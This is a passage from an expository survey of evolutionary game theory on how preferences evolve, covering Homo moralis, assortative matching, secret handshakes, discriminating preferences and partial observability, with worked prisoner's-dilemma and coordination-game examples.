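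With other payoffs, x can matter. In a version that Alger and Weibull use, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Rare cooperators again spread if σ is above 1/2, but they take over completely only if it is above 2/3. At σ = 0.6, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

### Homo moralis

In that calculation, each agent has a fixed strategy. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences survive when agents choose their strategies, nobody can see anybody's preferences, and like tends to meet like. Almost any continuous utility function may compete, including altruistic, spiteful and fairness-minded ones. The type that survives has the utility function

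u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x),

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term contains the agent's own fitness when it plays x and its opponent plays y. The second contains the fitness it would get if its opponent also played x. An agent with κ = 0 is an own-payoff maximiser. An agent with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on maxims that one could will as universal law. They call the whole family *Homo moralis*.

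They prove that *Homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against every type that behaves differently, and that a population that behaves in any other way is open to invasion. The idea behind the proof is short. Suppose that everyone plays x, and that a few newcomers play y. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident with probability 1 − σ, so newcomers earn

(1 − σ)·w(y, x) + σ·w(y, y)

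on average. This is exactly the utility that a *Homo moralis* with κ = σ attaches to playing y against x. Residents of this type have already chosen the strategy that maximises it. When they play x against each other, their utility is w(x, x), which is also their fitness. Rare newcomers can at best equal them.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4, an agent with degree of morality κ gains 6κ − 3 units of utility by cooperating, whatever its opponent does. It therefore cooperates when κ is above 1/2, which matches the condition for cooperators to spread.

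The theorem includes the 2001 results as a special case, because at σ = 0 the stable degree of morality is zero. In many games, any positive σ destabilises own-payoff maximisers. A positive σ makes no difference in problems where an agent's fitness depends only on its own action, or in two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because in both cases *Homo moralis* with κ below 1 behaves exactly like an own-payoff maximiser.

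In the externality game, a population of *Homo moralis* chooses an effort of m/(2 − k(1 + σ)). With k = 0.5, m = 1 and σ = 1/3, this effort is 0.75, the same as altruists with α = 1/3 choose among themselves. An own-payoff maximiser with hidden preferences can no longer invade this population, because one in three of its partners is another maximiser who also works less. It chooses an effort of about 0.68 and earns 0.465, while the residents earn 0.469.

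The maximiser also earned 0.465 when it met altruists who could see it, and the two payoffs are exactly equal. Altruists who can see their partner cut their own effort by a third of any reduction in the partner's. With σ = 1/3, a third of a newcomer's partners are of its own type and make the whole reduction. The newcomer faces the same average effort in both cases, so assortative matching reduces the payoff from low effort as much as altruists who can see their partner would, even though no one recognises their partner's type.

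Morality and altruism can lead to different choices in the coordination game. If everyone plays b, an altruist has no reason to switch to a, since this would reduce both agents' payoffs from 1 to 0. A *Homo moralis* gets a utility of 1 from playing b and 2κ from playing a, so it switches if κ is above 1/2. Rare newcomers who play a earn 2σ on average while the residents earn 1, so selection likewise favours a if σ is above 1/2.

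Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, so agents in their model cannot choose their partners or gain by imitating another type. The value of σ can also depend on how a trait is inherited. In Bergstrom's 1995 analysis of strategies that siblings use against each other, as Alger and Weibull describe it, stable behaviour is that of a *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 if a dominant gene carries the strategy. If a recessive gene carries it, stable behaviour is that of an agent who puts a weight of 3/5 on its own fitness, 1/5 on the Kantian term and 1/5 on its sibling's fitness.

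### Correlation in a population and in an agent's reasoning

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that, when like meets like, selection follows the same calculation as evidential decision theory. The average fitness of a strategy A is

Σ Pr(B | A)·w(A, B),

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible strategies B, and Pr(B | A) is the share of A-players' opponents who play B. Under EDT, an agent assigns an act A the expected utility Σ Pr(B | A)·u(A, B), where Pr(B | A) is now the probability that the opponent does B given that the agent itself does A. Under CDT, the probability of B does not change with the agent's choice, which corresponds to random matching. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an own-payoff maximiser following EDT cooperates if the probability that its opponent cooperates is more than 1/2 higher when it cooperates itself,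 and selection favours cooperators if σ is above 1/2.

The two probabilities share a formula, but one is a statistic about a population and the other is an agent's belief about its own case. If σ = 0.6 and half the population cooperates, cooperators meet cooperators 80% of the time and earn 5.8 on average, while defectors meet them 20% of the time and earn 5.2, so selection favours cooperation. But if a single cooperator with cooperative neighbours defected today, her neighbours would stay the same, so she would still meet a cooperator 80% of the time and would earn 8.8 on average.

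She need not cooperate under EDT either. If she already knows what her neighbours are like, her choice gives no further evidence about her partner, and she expects to gain 3 by defecting. The disadvantage of defecting appears only in later generations. If her children copy her and stay close to one another, they will often meet other defectors, and the average payoff for defectors remains 5.2.

Correlated matching can therefore spread cooperation among bacteria, which do not deliberate, and among agents who follow CDT and have the preferences of *Homo moralis*. The success of cooperators in such a population is not evidence that selection favours EDT. A test of that has to make the decision procedures themselves compete, as researchers have done in simulations.

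### When agents choose their partners

So far, σ has come from outside the model. But people choose whom to deal with, and their preferences affect that choice. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that Newton let the degree of assortativity evolve in a 2017 model and found that Kantian preferences can prevail if their holders match only with each other. Wang and Wu go further and derive the matching from the agents' preferences.

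In the model, two agents who pair up can agree on how to play, and can use a coin toss to decide who takes which role. Neither can force the other to keep the agreement, so both must want to keep it. An outcome is stable if every pair has such an agreement and no two agents both strictly prefer each other to their current partners. A type is dominant if it earns at least as much as any rival type in every stable outcome, whatever the types' shares of the population.

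When types are visible, own-payoff maximisers are dominant if they would keep the most productive agreement in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma they would break an agreement to cooperate, so they earn 4 from each other, while agents who can sustain cooperation pair up and earn 7.

Agents who care only about the pair's total payoff have the opposite weakness. Wang and Wu describe a game in which the largest total, 10, requires one partner to take 8 and the other 2. Because such agents do not care how the total is divided, they may go on accepting 2 from partners who take 8. Two other types avoid both weaknesses and are dominant in every game of this kind:

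- An agent of the first type insists on the largest total and then wants as much of it as possible for itself. If it gets too little, it can leave and share the total equally with another of its type.
- An agent of the second type, which Wang and Wu call parochial efficient, values only encounters with its own type, and within those it maximises the total.

Under incomplete information, agents see only public labels, which carry some information about type. The first type can now lose its advantage. An agent may stay in a poor match because a new partner could belong to another type and break the agreement. A parochial efficient agent gets no utility from other types, so this risk does not deter it. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient agents remain dominant. In every stable outcome, agents pair only with others who have the same label, and the holders of any label that may include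 parochial efficient agents achieve the largest total.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that own-payoff maximisers and parochial cooperators must have different labels in any stable outcome, because an own-payoff maximiser would not keep an agreement to cooperate. Free choice of partners therefore reveals preferences that began hidden, and the case for own-payoff maximisers depended on those preferences staying hidden. But this result covers only outcomes that nobody wants to leave. Wang and Wu do not model how agents come to recognise each other, and they assume that agents can find new partners without any loss of payoff.

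### Wrong beliefs and offsetting biases

The argument for own-payoff maximisers also requires them to know how their opponents behave on average. Gamba objects that people often learn only from their own experience, and shows that hidden altruists can then survive even under random matching.

Her example is a short version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If the first player stops, she gets 1 and the second player gets 0. If she continues and the second player stops, he gets 2 and she gets 0. If he continues too, she chooses either 3 for herself and 1 for him or 2 for herself and 4 for him. Altruists, who want the largest total, always continue and choose the second option at the end. Suppose own-payoff maximisers expect little cooperation and so stop at the first opportunity in either role.

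If a share q of the population is altruistic and each agent is equally likely to move first or second, altruists earn 3q on average and maximisers earn 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population. The maximisers are then too pessimistic, but they never find out, because they always stop before seeing what the other player would have done. In a population of altruists, a pessimistic maximiser earns 1.5, an altruist earns 3, and a maximiser with correct beliefs would earn 3.5. Hidden altruists therefore keep their advantage only as long as no maximiser experiments and learns from the result.

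Two biases may also survive selection because they offset each other. In *The Endowment Effect as a Blessing* (2018), Frenkel, Heller and Teper suggest that this happened with two errors in trading. People tend to overvalue what they own, which makes them trade too little. They also tend not to ask why the other party is willing to trade, which makes them trade too much. Someone with both errors may trade about as often as someone with neither.

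The externality game allows the same kind of offset. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, own-payoff maximisers choose an effort of 0.667. Overestimating the basic return by 10% makes an agent work harder, and spite with α = −0.3 makes it work less. Against partners who choose 0.667, the two biases cancel exactly, so an agent with both also chooses 0.667 and earns 0.444. An agent with only one would earn 0.442. If mutations remove one bias at a time, each such mutation therefore fails, and both biases can persist even when nobody can observe them.

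Whether the two errors cancel depends on the game. If k is −0.5 instead, own-payoff maximisers choose 0.4 and earn 0.160. The doubly biased agent chooses 0.48 against them and earns about 0.154, because in this game spite adds to its effort instead of offsetting the other bias. Such a pair of biases can last only where agents mostly meet problems in which the errors cancel.

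## The view that selection favours efficient outcomes, whatever the preferences

In the two-firm market, a population of spiteful firms with α = −1/3 resists newcomers with any other α. Each firm produces 0.375 and earns 0.094, but each would earn 0.125 if both produced 0.25. Suppose a newcomer produced 0.375 against spiteful firms and 0.25 against its own kind. It would earn as much as the residents when it met one of them, as it nearly always would, and more when it met its own kind. No value of α makes a firm behave this way, so such a newcomer cannot appear in a model where only α varies.

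Dekel and colleagues remove this restriction. In their model, agents meet at random and play a symmetric game with a finite number of actions, and a type can be any utility function over the pairs of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a type is any four numbers, one for each cell of the table. The numbers might describe altruism or spite, but also a taste for doing what the opponent does, or indifference between all outcomes. The results below assume that agents always see each other's preferences.

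### The test for stability

A population in this model consists of one or more types and an equilibrium that specifies how each type plays against each other type. To be stable, all its types must earn the same average fitness, since otherwise their shares would change. It must also withstand a small group of newcomers of any type, who must either earn less than the residents or earn the same and coexist with them. Dekel and his co-authors have to allow coexistence because many utility functions lead to the same behaviour.

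After the newcomers arrive, residents go on playing against each other as before. But nobody has met a newcomer before, so an encounter with one could settle into any equilibrium between the two types. The population is unstable if the newcomers get more than the residents in any of these equilibria.

### The secret handshake

The idea that efficient newcomers can displace inefficient residents comes from Robson (1990), *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. His agents have strategies instead of preferences. In the coordination game described earlier, where two players earn 2 each if both play a and 1 each if both play b, a population that plays b resists newcomers who always play a.

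Robson's newcomer carries a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and that the residents ignore. When the newcomer meets an agent without the signal, it plays b and earns 1, as residents do with each other. When it meets an agent with the signal, both play a and earn 2. If newcomers make up a share ε of the population, they average 1 + ε while the residents average 1. The newcomers therefore do better at every value of ε, and they spread until everyone plays a.

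In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4, newcomers with a secret handshake cooperate with each other and defect against residents, who always defect. When newcomers make up a fraction ε of the population, they average 4 + 3ε while the residents average 4, so their advantage is tiny while they are rare. If agents leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, newcomers who start at 0.1% of the population need about 1,200 generations to reach 1%, then only about 140 more to reach half.

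A costly signal makes it harder still for newcomers to get started. If the signal lowers fitness by 0.3, they earn more than defectors only once they make up over 10% of the population. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya study costly signals in a repeated version of the game and find that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time, even as mutations become extremely rare. Cooperation is not guaranteed to last, because a mimic that gives the signal and then defects earns 10 from every cooperator it meets.

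### Why an inefficient population is unstable

When agents see each other's preferences, the preferences serve as the signal, and no mimic can copy them without having them. Suppose that all residents have the same preferences and earn r from each other, while the efficient outcome would give them e, which is more than r. A few newcomers then enter who are indifferent between all outcomes.

Every action is a best response for an indifferent agent, so it can play against residents exactly as they play against each other. Residents see that it is different, but they care only about the actions played, so their usual action is still a best response. Each side then earns r. When two indifferent newcomers meet, they can play the efficient strategy and earn e. Newcomers average (1 − ε)r + εe and residents average r, so the population fails the test.

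Indifferent agents have no reason to prefer the efficient strategy, so it may seem odd that they would be so well organised. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, describe a newcomer with the preferences of a player in a coordination game, who in the prisoner's dilemma would rather cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. This newcomer has a reason to defect against residents who always defect, and mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium between two of its kind. But mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium between them, and newcomers who expected each other to defect would gain nothing.

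The proof therefore shows that an inefficient population can be invaded, but not that an invasion is likely. Heifetz and colleagues make a related complaint about work that looks only for stable populations. They argue that predicting which preferences will emerge requires modelling how the mix of types changes over time.

### When efficient outcomes are stable

Dekel and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a stable outcome must be efficient. If several types coexist, each must earn the efficient fitness against its own kind and against the others. They also prove that an efficient outcome is stable if it is a strict Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Such an outcome is stable when everyone in the population wants to play the efficient strategy whatever their opponent does. A newcomer that plays anything else against them loses fitness in nearly every encounter. It cannot make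 up the loss with its own kind, since no strategy earns more against itself than the efficient one.

In the coordination game, a is therefore stable and b is not, whereas both are stable when preferences are hidden.

An efficient outcome that is not a strict equilibrium may also be unstable, as in a game from *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018). Two agents get 10 each if both play C and nothing if both play D. If one plays C and the other plays D, the first gets 12 and the second gets 18. If both use the same strategy, they do best by playing C with probability 3/4, which gives each an average of 11.25.

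Residents will randomise like this only if they are indifferent between C and D when their opponent does the same. If a newcomer uses the same 3/4 mixture against a resident, the resident is therefore indifferent, and in one equilibrium it plays C and the newcomer earns 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 = 12. The efficient outcome is therefore unstable, and since no inefficient outcome can be stable, the game has no stable outcome. If the unequal payoffs were 15 and 15 instead of 12 and 18, the newcomer would earn 11.25 whatever the resident did, and the efficient outcome would be stable.

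### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Players who maximise their own payoffs cannot sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can be stable among residents with certain other preferences. We can find these preferences by elimination.

Agents who prefer to cooperate whatever happens fail at once, because a newcomer that always defects earns 10 against them, while they earn 7 with each other.

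Ordinary conditional cooperators also fail, though less obviously. Suppose a resident's utility is its own fitness, minus 4 units of guilt if it defects against a cooperator. It then values exploiting a cooperator at 6 and mutual cooperation at 7. If its opponent cooperates with probability q, the resident values cooperating at 1 + 6q and defecting at 4 + 2q, so it cooperates when q is above 3/4. If a newcomer defects 20% of the time, q is 0.8 and the resident still cooperates. The newcomer earns 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6, more than the 7 that residents earn with each other.

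Less guilt would narrow the limit but not remove it. Any agent that strictly prefers to cooperate with a sure cooperator will tolerate a small risk of defection, which a newcomer can exploit. An agent that strictly prefers to defect against a sure cooperator cannot sustain cooperation even with its own kind. A stable type must therefore be indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its opponent is sure to cooperate.

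It must also strictly prefer to defect when there is any chance that its opponent will defect, because otherwise it would cooperate with a defector in some equilibrium. For example, an agent that wants only to avoid being exploited has both properties. Its utility is 0 if it cooperates and its opponent defects, and 1 otherwise.

| Resident type | Response to a sure cooperator | Response to a possible defector | Newcomer's best result against it |
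|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | cooperates | cooperates | 10, by always defecting |
| Guilt of 4 units | cooperates | cooperates if the risk is below 25% | nearly 7.75, by defecting almost 25% of the time |
| Indifferent to everything | either action | either action | 10, by always defecting |
| Averse only to being exploited | either action | defects | 7, by always cooperating |

Only the last type makes cooperation stable, if we count utility functions that always lead to the same choices as one type. A newcomer that defects even occasionally gets at most 4 from it, and one that always cooperates gets at most 7. But the result depends on exact indifference. If these agents came to like exploiting cooperators even slightly, they would stop cooperating with each other and their payoff would fall to 4. Their cooperation also depends on habit, since mutual defection is another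 equilibrium between them. The stability test assumes that residents keep playing as they did before the newcomers arrived, so it doesn't check whether they might start defecting on their own.

### One behaviour, many preferences

Selection constrains preferences far less in the coordination game, though it still determines what agents do. No agent can earn more than 2 in any encounter, so newcomers cannot do better than a population that plays a, whatever its reasons for playing a. The two agents in this game always receive the same fitness, so its outcomes are ranked identically by altruists, own-payoff maximisers and mildly spiteful agents, who subtract half of their opponent's fitness from their own. Even a population of indifferent agents is stable if they happen to play a.

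In the earlier models, by contrast, selection picked out one value of α and the outcome was usually inefficient. The proof of Dekel and colleagues covers games with finitely many actions, but the same handshake works in the two-firm market. Indifferent newcomers produce 0.375 against the spiteful residents and 0.25 against each other, so they average about 0.03ε more than the residents. The same method can displace own-payoff maximisers, who earn only 0.111 from each other, and altruistic partners with α = 1/3, who earn 0.469 where 0.5 is possible.

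"Efficient" here means efficient for the two players only. Two firms that produce 0.25 each have formed a cartel, which raises the price to 0.5, twice what customers pay when both firms are spiteful.

DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that spite and moderate altruism are stable in the earlier models because the restricted set of preferences rules out the secret handshake. Which result applies depends on which preferences agents can inherit. If they can inherit only more or less concern for others, there will be no handshake, and the stable value of α is the better prediction. If they can inherit a wide range of preferences, inefficiency is harder to sustain. Herold and Kuzmics hold that a model should allow every preference unless there is a good reason to exclude some, such as a biological constraint. They find that even Dekel and his co-authors exclude an important class.

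### Preferences about the opponent's type

The utility functions considered so far depend only on the two agents' actions. People also care about whom they are dealing with. Herold and Kuzmics cite an experiment in which Charness and Levine (2007) set workers' wages by both an employer's choice and luck. Workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether a generous employer had been unlucky or a mean one had been lucky.

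A preference that depends directly on the opponent's happiness can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a spiteful agent is happy exactly when its opponent is unhappy, and its opponent is an altruist who is happy exactly when the spiteful agent is happy. The spiteful agent is then happy exactly when it is unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by giving every agent a type and letting utility depend on the opponent's type and on both actions. They call a preference discriminating if it treats different types differently in the same situation. Otherwise, they keep the model of Dekel and his co-authors almost unchanged.

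With this one change, efficiency is no longer necessary. In one example, everyone in the population cooperates half the time in the prisoner's dilemma and earns 5.5 on average. When matched with its own type, each agent prefers to do the opposite of its opponent, and the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is to cooperate with probability 1/2. When matched with any other type, it wants to minimize the opponent's fitness, so it defects.

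Newcomers with a secret handshake can no longer pass as residents. They get at most 4 from the residents and 7 from each other, so they average no more than 4 + 3ε. Residents average at least 5.5 − 1.5ε, which is higher as long as ε is below 1/3. The residents would repel newcomers who are more generous in the same way, since they punish every agent not of their own type.

The general result uses the minmax value, the highest fitness an agent can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 4, because a defector gets at least that much. Herold and Kuzmics prove that when observation is perfect or nearly perfect, any outcome in which both agents use the same strategy can be stable if it gives them more than the minmax value. Their definition of stability is stricter than the one above, because the residents must all be of one type, have only one equilibrium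 among themselves, and earn strictly more than any small group of newcomers.

A population that cooperates just 1% of the time can therefore be stable. Pure defectors earn exactly 4 and cannot push newcomers below that, so a secret handshake still works against them and their population is not stable. In the two-firm market, a firm can drive its rival's profit to zero by flooding the market, so by the same reasoning discriminating firms could sustain the spiteful outcome, the own-payoff maximisers' outcome or the cartel.

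The result also extends to agents who face games drawn at random from several and know which one they are playing. Fully discriminating agents can then sustain any combination of outcomes whose average payoff is above the average minmax value. They may do worse in one game than they could guarantee themselves, if other games make up for it. Selection would therefore allow customs that are harmful in one kind of problem, as long as outsiders who abandoned them would suffer enough in other kinds.

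Herold and Kuzmics compare their theorem with one by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, in which players choose commitment devices that can respond to the opponent's device. In that theorem too, each player's device carries out the agreed strategy if the opponent has the expected device and punishes the opponent otherwise.

### Can efficient populations resist drift?

Discriminating preferences also cast doubt on the stability of efficient populations. Suppose everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and has the aversion to exploitation described above. A variant appears that behaves the same way towards everyone now alive, but would want only to maximise the fitness of agents of some type that does not yet exist. Until that type appears, the variant earns the same as the residents and may replace them by chance. If the new type then appears, it defects, everyone cooperates with it, and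 it earns 10.

Herold and Kuzmics show that populations without discriminating preferences are open to this kind of drift in any game whose highest payoff exceeds the efficient one, as 10 exceeds 7 here. Fully discriminating residents are protected because they would treat the harmless variant as an outsider and punish it. However, drift could take a very long time and needs an unlikely sequence of mutations, so it is a more remote threat to efficient cooperation than a newcomer that profits immediately.

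Hostility to outsiders works only if outsiders cannot avoid it. If newcomers could leave the residents and pair with each other, they would earn 7 while the residents earned 5.5. Wang and Wu call the indirect evolutionary approach incomplete unless it considers how preferences affect who meets whom, and this effect could reverse the result when residents punish outsiders. Recognising many types may also reduce fitness, a possibility the model ignores. Where people cannot easily leave, though, Herold and Kuzmics expect separate societies to settle on very different ways of playing the same game.

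### Buyers and sellers, males and females

All these models draw both agents from one population. But in many interactions the roles are fixed, so that sellers, for example, compete with other sellers to leave successors, and buyers with other buyers. Tu and Juang extend the test of Dekel and his co-authors to such cases, again with preferences that depend only on actions. Newcomers may enter several populations at once, but their invasion fails if they earn less than the residents in even one of them. Once the newcomers in that population die out, those in the other populations lose their partners.

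With full observation, a stable outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Tu and Juang illustrate this with a game that the biologist Richard Dawkins used to describe conflict over caring for offspring. The male's fitness comes first in each cell.

| | Female coy | Female fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Male faithful** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
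| **Male philandering** | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

Own-payoff maximisers have only one equilibrium, in which males are faithful with probability 5/8 and females are coy with probability 5/6. Males then average 2.5 and females 1.25. But faithful males and fast females, who earn 5 each, can be stable under other preferences. This happens, for example, if females are indifferent between being coy and fast when a male is certain to be faithful but otherwise prefer to be coy, and males are indifferent between being faithful and philandering when a female is certain to be fast but otherwise prefer to be faithful. Resident females respond to a philandering newcomer by being coy, so he earns nothing from them. The females' preferences work much like the aversion to exploitation that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

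Fixed roles can also make an unequal outcome stable. The game with payoffs of 12 and 18 had no stable outcome when all players came from a single population. With two populations, members of one can always play C and earn 12 while members of the other always play D and earn 18. This outcome is a Pareto-efficient strict Nash equilibrium, and Tu and Juang prove that any such equilibrium is stable when there are two populations.

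Selection need not maximise the total fitness of the two populations. Suppose that the residents of both populations earn 4 in a Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium, and that a pair of newcomers could instead earn 10 and 3. The newcomers who earn 3 die out, so the invasion fails. If every lineage filled both roles equally often, the newcomers would average 6.5 from each other and could invade.

With three populations, even a Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium may be unstable. In one of Tu and Juang's examples, whenever newcomers from two populations meet a resident of the third, one newcomer makes a sacrifice to help the other. Newcomers from population 2 help those from population 1, those from population 1 help those from population 3, and those from population 3 help those from population 2. They all gain more from the help they receive than they lose from the help they give, so they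 spread in all three populations. Tu and Juang rule this out with a stronger condition, under which any group that changes its strategies lowers its members' combined fitness. An equilibrium that meets this condition is stable for any number of populations.

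## How much observation the results need

The theorems about efficiency assume that agents always see each other's preferences, and the theorems about own-payoff maximisers assume that they never do. Most encounters fall in between. For example, a trader may know one partner's character by reputation but nothing about the next partner.

Dekel and his co-authors describe such cases with a single number, p. When two agents meet, each independently learns the other's preferences with probability p. An agent that learns nothing knows only how common each type is, and doesn't know whether its opponent has learned its preferences. The model assumes that agents never misidentify each other's preferences.

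### An inefficient equilibrium that falls at any p above zero

Consider a coordination game with the following payoffs. Each entry is the fitness of the agent whose choice labels the row.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 2 |

Everyone playing A and everyone playing B are both strict equilibria, but B is inefficient. When preferences are hidden, a population that plays B is stable.

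Now suppose that a few newcomers arrive who play A if they recognise one of their own and play B otherwise. They earn 2 from residents, just as residents earn from each other. When two newcomers meet, there are four possibilities:

- Both recognise each other, with probability p², and each earns 6.
- Only the first recognises the second, with probability p(1 − p), and the first earns 0.
- Only the second recognises the first, with probability p(1 − p), and the first earns 5.
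- Neither recognises the other, with probability (1 − p)², and each earns 2.

On average, a newcomer therefore earns

6p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p + 3p²

from another newcomer. This is more than 2 for every p above zero, so the newcomers spread and B is unstable. At p = 0.1 they earn 2.13 from each other, and at p = 0.5 they earn 3.25.

When p is small, two newcomers hardly ever both recognise each other. Their advantage comes almost entirely from meetings in which only one recognises the other. The one that recognises its partner plays A against B and gets 0 instead of 2, but the partner gets 5 instead of 2. The pair gains 1 in total, and each newcomer is equally likely to gain or lose.

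An own-payoff maximiser would not make this sacrifice at low p. If it recognises a newcomer, it expects 6p from A and 2 + 3p from B, so it prefers A only when p is above 2/3. The newcomers therefore need other preferences. They might be indifferent between all outcomes, or they might value playing A together at 100 instead of 6. With the second preference, they prefer A when they recognise another newcomer, provided p is above about 2%.

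The result also depends on what happens when the two agents choose differently. In the earlier coordination game, a pair earns 2 each if both play a, 1 each if both play b, and nothing if they choose differently. Newcomers who play a when they recognise each other, and b otherwise, earn an average of 2p² + (1 − p)² from each other, where p is the chance that an agent recognises the other. This exceeds 1, the payoff from both playing b, only if p is above 2/3. At lower p, newcomers lose too much from meetings in which only one recognises the other, and the population can go on playing b.

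This barrier disappears if recognition is always mutual. Suppose both agents see each other's preferences in a share p of meetings, and neither does in the rest. Two newcomers who meet then always make the same choice. They earn 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from each other on average, so b falls at any p above zero.

### Cooperation that needs p = 1

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4, cooperation can be stable at p = 1, but only if residents have the aversion to exploitation described earlier, which makes them defect whenever the opponent might. At any lower p, this aversion prevents cooperation.

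Suppose a few newcomers arrive who defect against residents. A resident that does not recognise its opponent now faces a small risk of defection, so it defects. A resident that recognises a fellow resident knows that the other may not have recognised it, and may therefore defect. So it defects too, and everyone's payoff falls to 4. Residents who tolerated a little risk would avoid this collapse, but newcomers could exploit them, as they could at p = 1.

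If the newcomers cooperate when they recognise their own kind, they earn 4 + 3p from each other, while the residents earn 4. The same newcomers can invade a population that has always defected. In this game, universal defection is therefore stable at p = 0, universal cooperation can be stable at p = 1, and neither is stable when p is between 0 and 1.

Heifetz and colleagues trace such gaps to a conflict between two requirements for stability. A stable outcome must be efficient when agents can observe each other, and must be a Nash equilibrium when they can't. Mutual cooperation is efficient but not a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the reverse.

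A population with no stable outcome can still change slowly. While newcomers make up a small share ε of the population, their advantage over defectors is only 3pε. They take about 1,200 generations to grow from 0.1% to 1% of the population when p = 1, and about 120,000 when p = 0.01.

The result would again change if recognition were simultaneous. Residents averse to exploitation could cooperate in the share p of meetings where both agents recognise each other, defect in the rest, and average 4 + 3p. Both agents would know which kind of meeting they were in, so the risk of defection by unrecognised opponents would no longer deter them from cooperating when they recognise each other.

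### Results near the two extremes

Dekel and his co-authors check whether their results hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent. Most of the results about outcomes in which everyone plays the same action without randomising still hold.

When p is close enough to 1, a stable outcome must still be efficient. Newcomers who almost always recognise each other earn nearly the efficient payoff when they meet, which is more than an inefficient population earns. When p is close enough to 0, a stable outcome must still be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that departs from the usual behaviour mostly goes unrecognised. For example, a defector among cooperators earns at least 10(1 − p) + 4p even if everyone who recognises it defects. This is more than 7 when p is below 1/2.

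The exception is inefficient strict equilibria. They are always stable at p = 0, but some, like B in the first coordination game, become unstable as soon as p is positive. An equilibrium that is both strict and efficient doesn't have this problem. Residents who always play A in that game are stable at every p, because a newcomer loses 1 whenever it plays B against them and can't average more than 6 with its own kind.

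Tu and Juang use the same p in their model of several populations, and they also check robustness only for outcomes without randomising. How close p must be to 0 or 1 depends on the payoffs, so we cannot tell which result applies from a figure such as "90% observation" alone.

### Distortions that shrink as observation falls

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents must choose between two very different actions. In the externality game, where they can choose any level of effort, distortions weaken as observation decreases, and there is no threshold level of observation above zero.

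In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues suppose that both agents see each other's preferences in a share p of meetings and that neither does in the rest. The agents again vary in overconfidence, the amount τ by which they overestimate the basic return m. For k between −1 and 1, the population converges on

τ = 2pk²m / [8 − 4k − 2k² + (1 − p)k³].

With m = 1, this gives the following values.

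| Share of meetings with observation | Surviving τ among partners (k = 0.5) | Surviving τ among rivals (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.091 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Halving observation roughly halves the bias. Realists win only if agents never observe each other or if k = 0, so that neither agent's effort affects the other.

As in the theorem about small distortions, the loss grows with the square of τ, while the gain from the opponent's response now grows in proportion to both τ and p. However small p is, the gain exceeds the loss when τ is small enough. But when p is small, the surviving bias may be too slight to notice. At p = 0.01, partners overestimate the return on effort by less than 0.1 per cent.

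Heifetz and his co-authors derive the same formula by assuming instead that agents always see each other but that a share 1 − p of their problems involve no interaction (k = 0). In both the first model's hidden meetings and the second's solitary problems, overconfidence distorts an agent's own effort without changing anyone else's. We therefore can't tell from the surviving bias alone whether agents are hard to read or often act alone.

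### Gauthier's translucent agents

In these models, an agent may fail to recognise its opponent but never mistakes it for another type. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier considered such mistakes. He compared a straightforward maximiser, which always pursues its own payoff, with a constrained maximiser, which cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. He supposed people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing but not with certainty.

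Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m now be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let e be the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one that has misjudged it. If neither happens, both agents defect and earn 4. In the prisoner's dilemma above, whose payoffs are spaced like those in Gauthier's standard example, the four kinds of meeting give these average payoffs:

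- A constrained maximiser earns 4 + 3m against its own kind.
- A constrained maximiser earns 4 − 3e against a straightforward one.
- A straightforward maximiser earns 4 + 6e against a constrained one.
- A straightforward maximiser earns 4 against its own kind.

Across the whole population, constrained maximisers average 4 + 3rm − 3(1 − r)e and straightforward ones average 4 + 6re. Constrained maximisers do better when rm > (1 + r)e, or

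m/e > 1 + 1/r.

The last column of the table below gives this condition for agents that cooperate unless they see that the opponent is a straightforward maximiser. If they see this with probability p, then m = 1 and e = 1 − p, so the condition becomes p > 1/(1 + r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | m must exceed e by a factor of | Highest tolerable e if m = 0.9 | p needed by agents that trust unless warned |
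|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 11 | 8% | 91% |
| 50% | 3 | 30% | 67% |
| nearly 100% | 2 | 45% | 50% |

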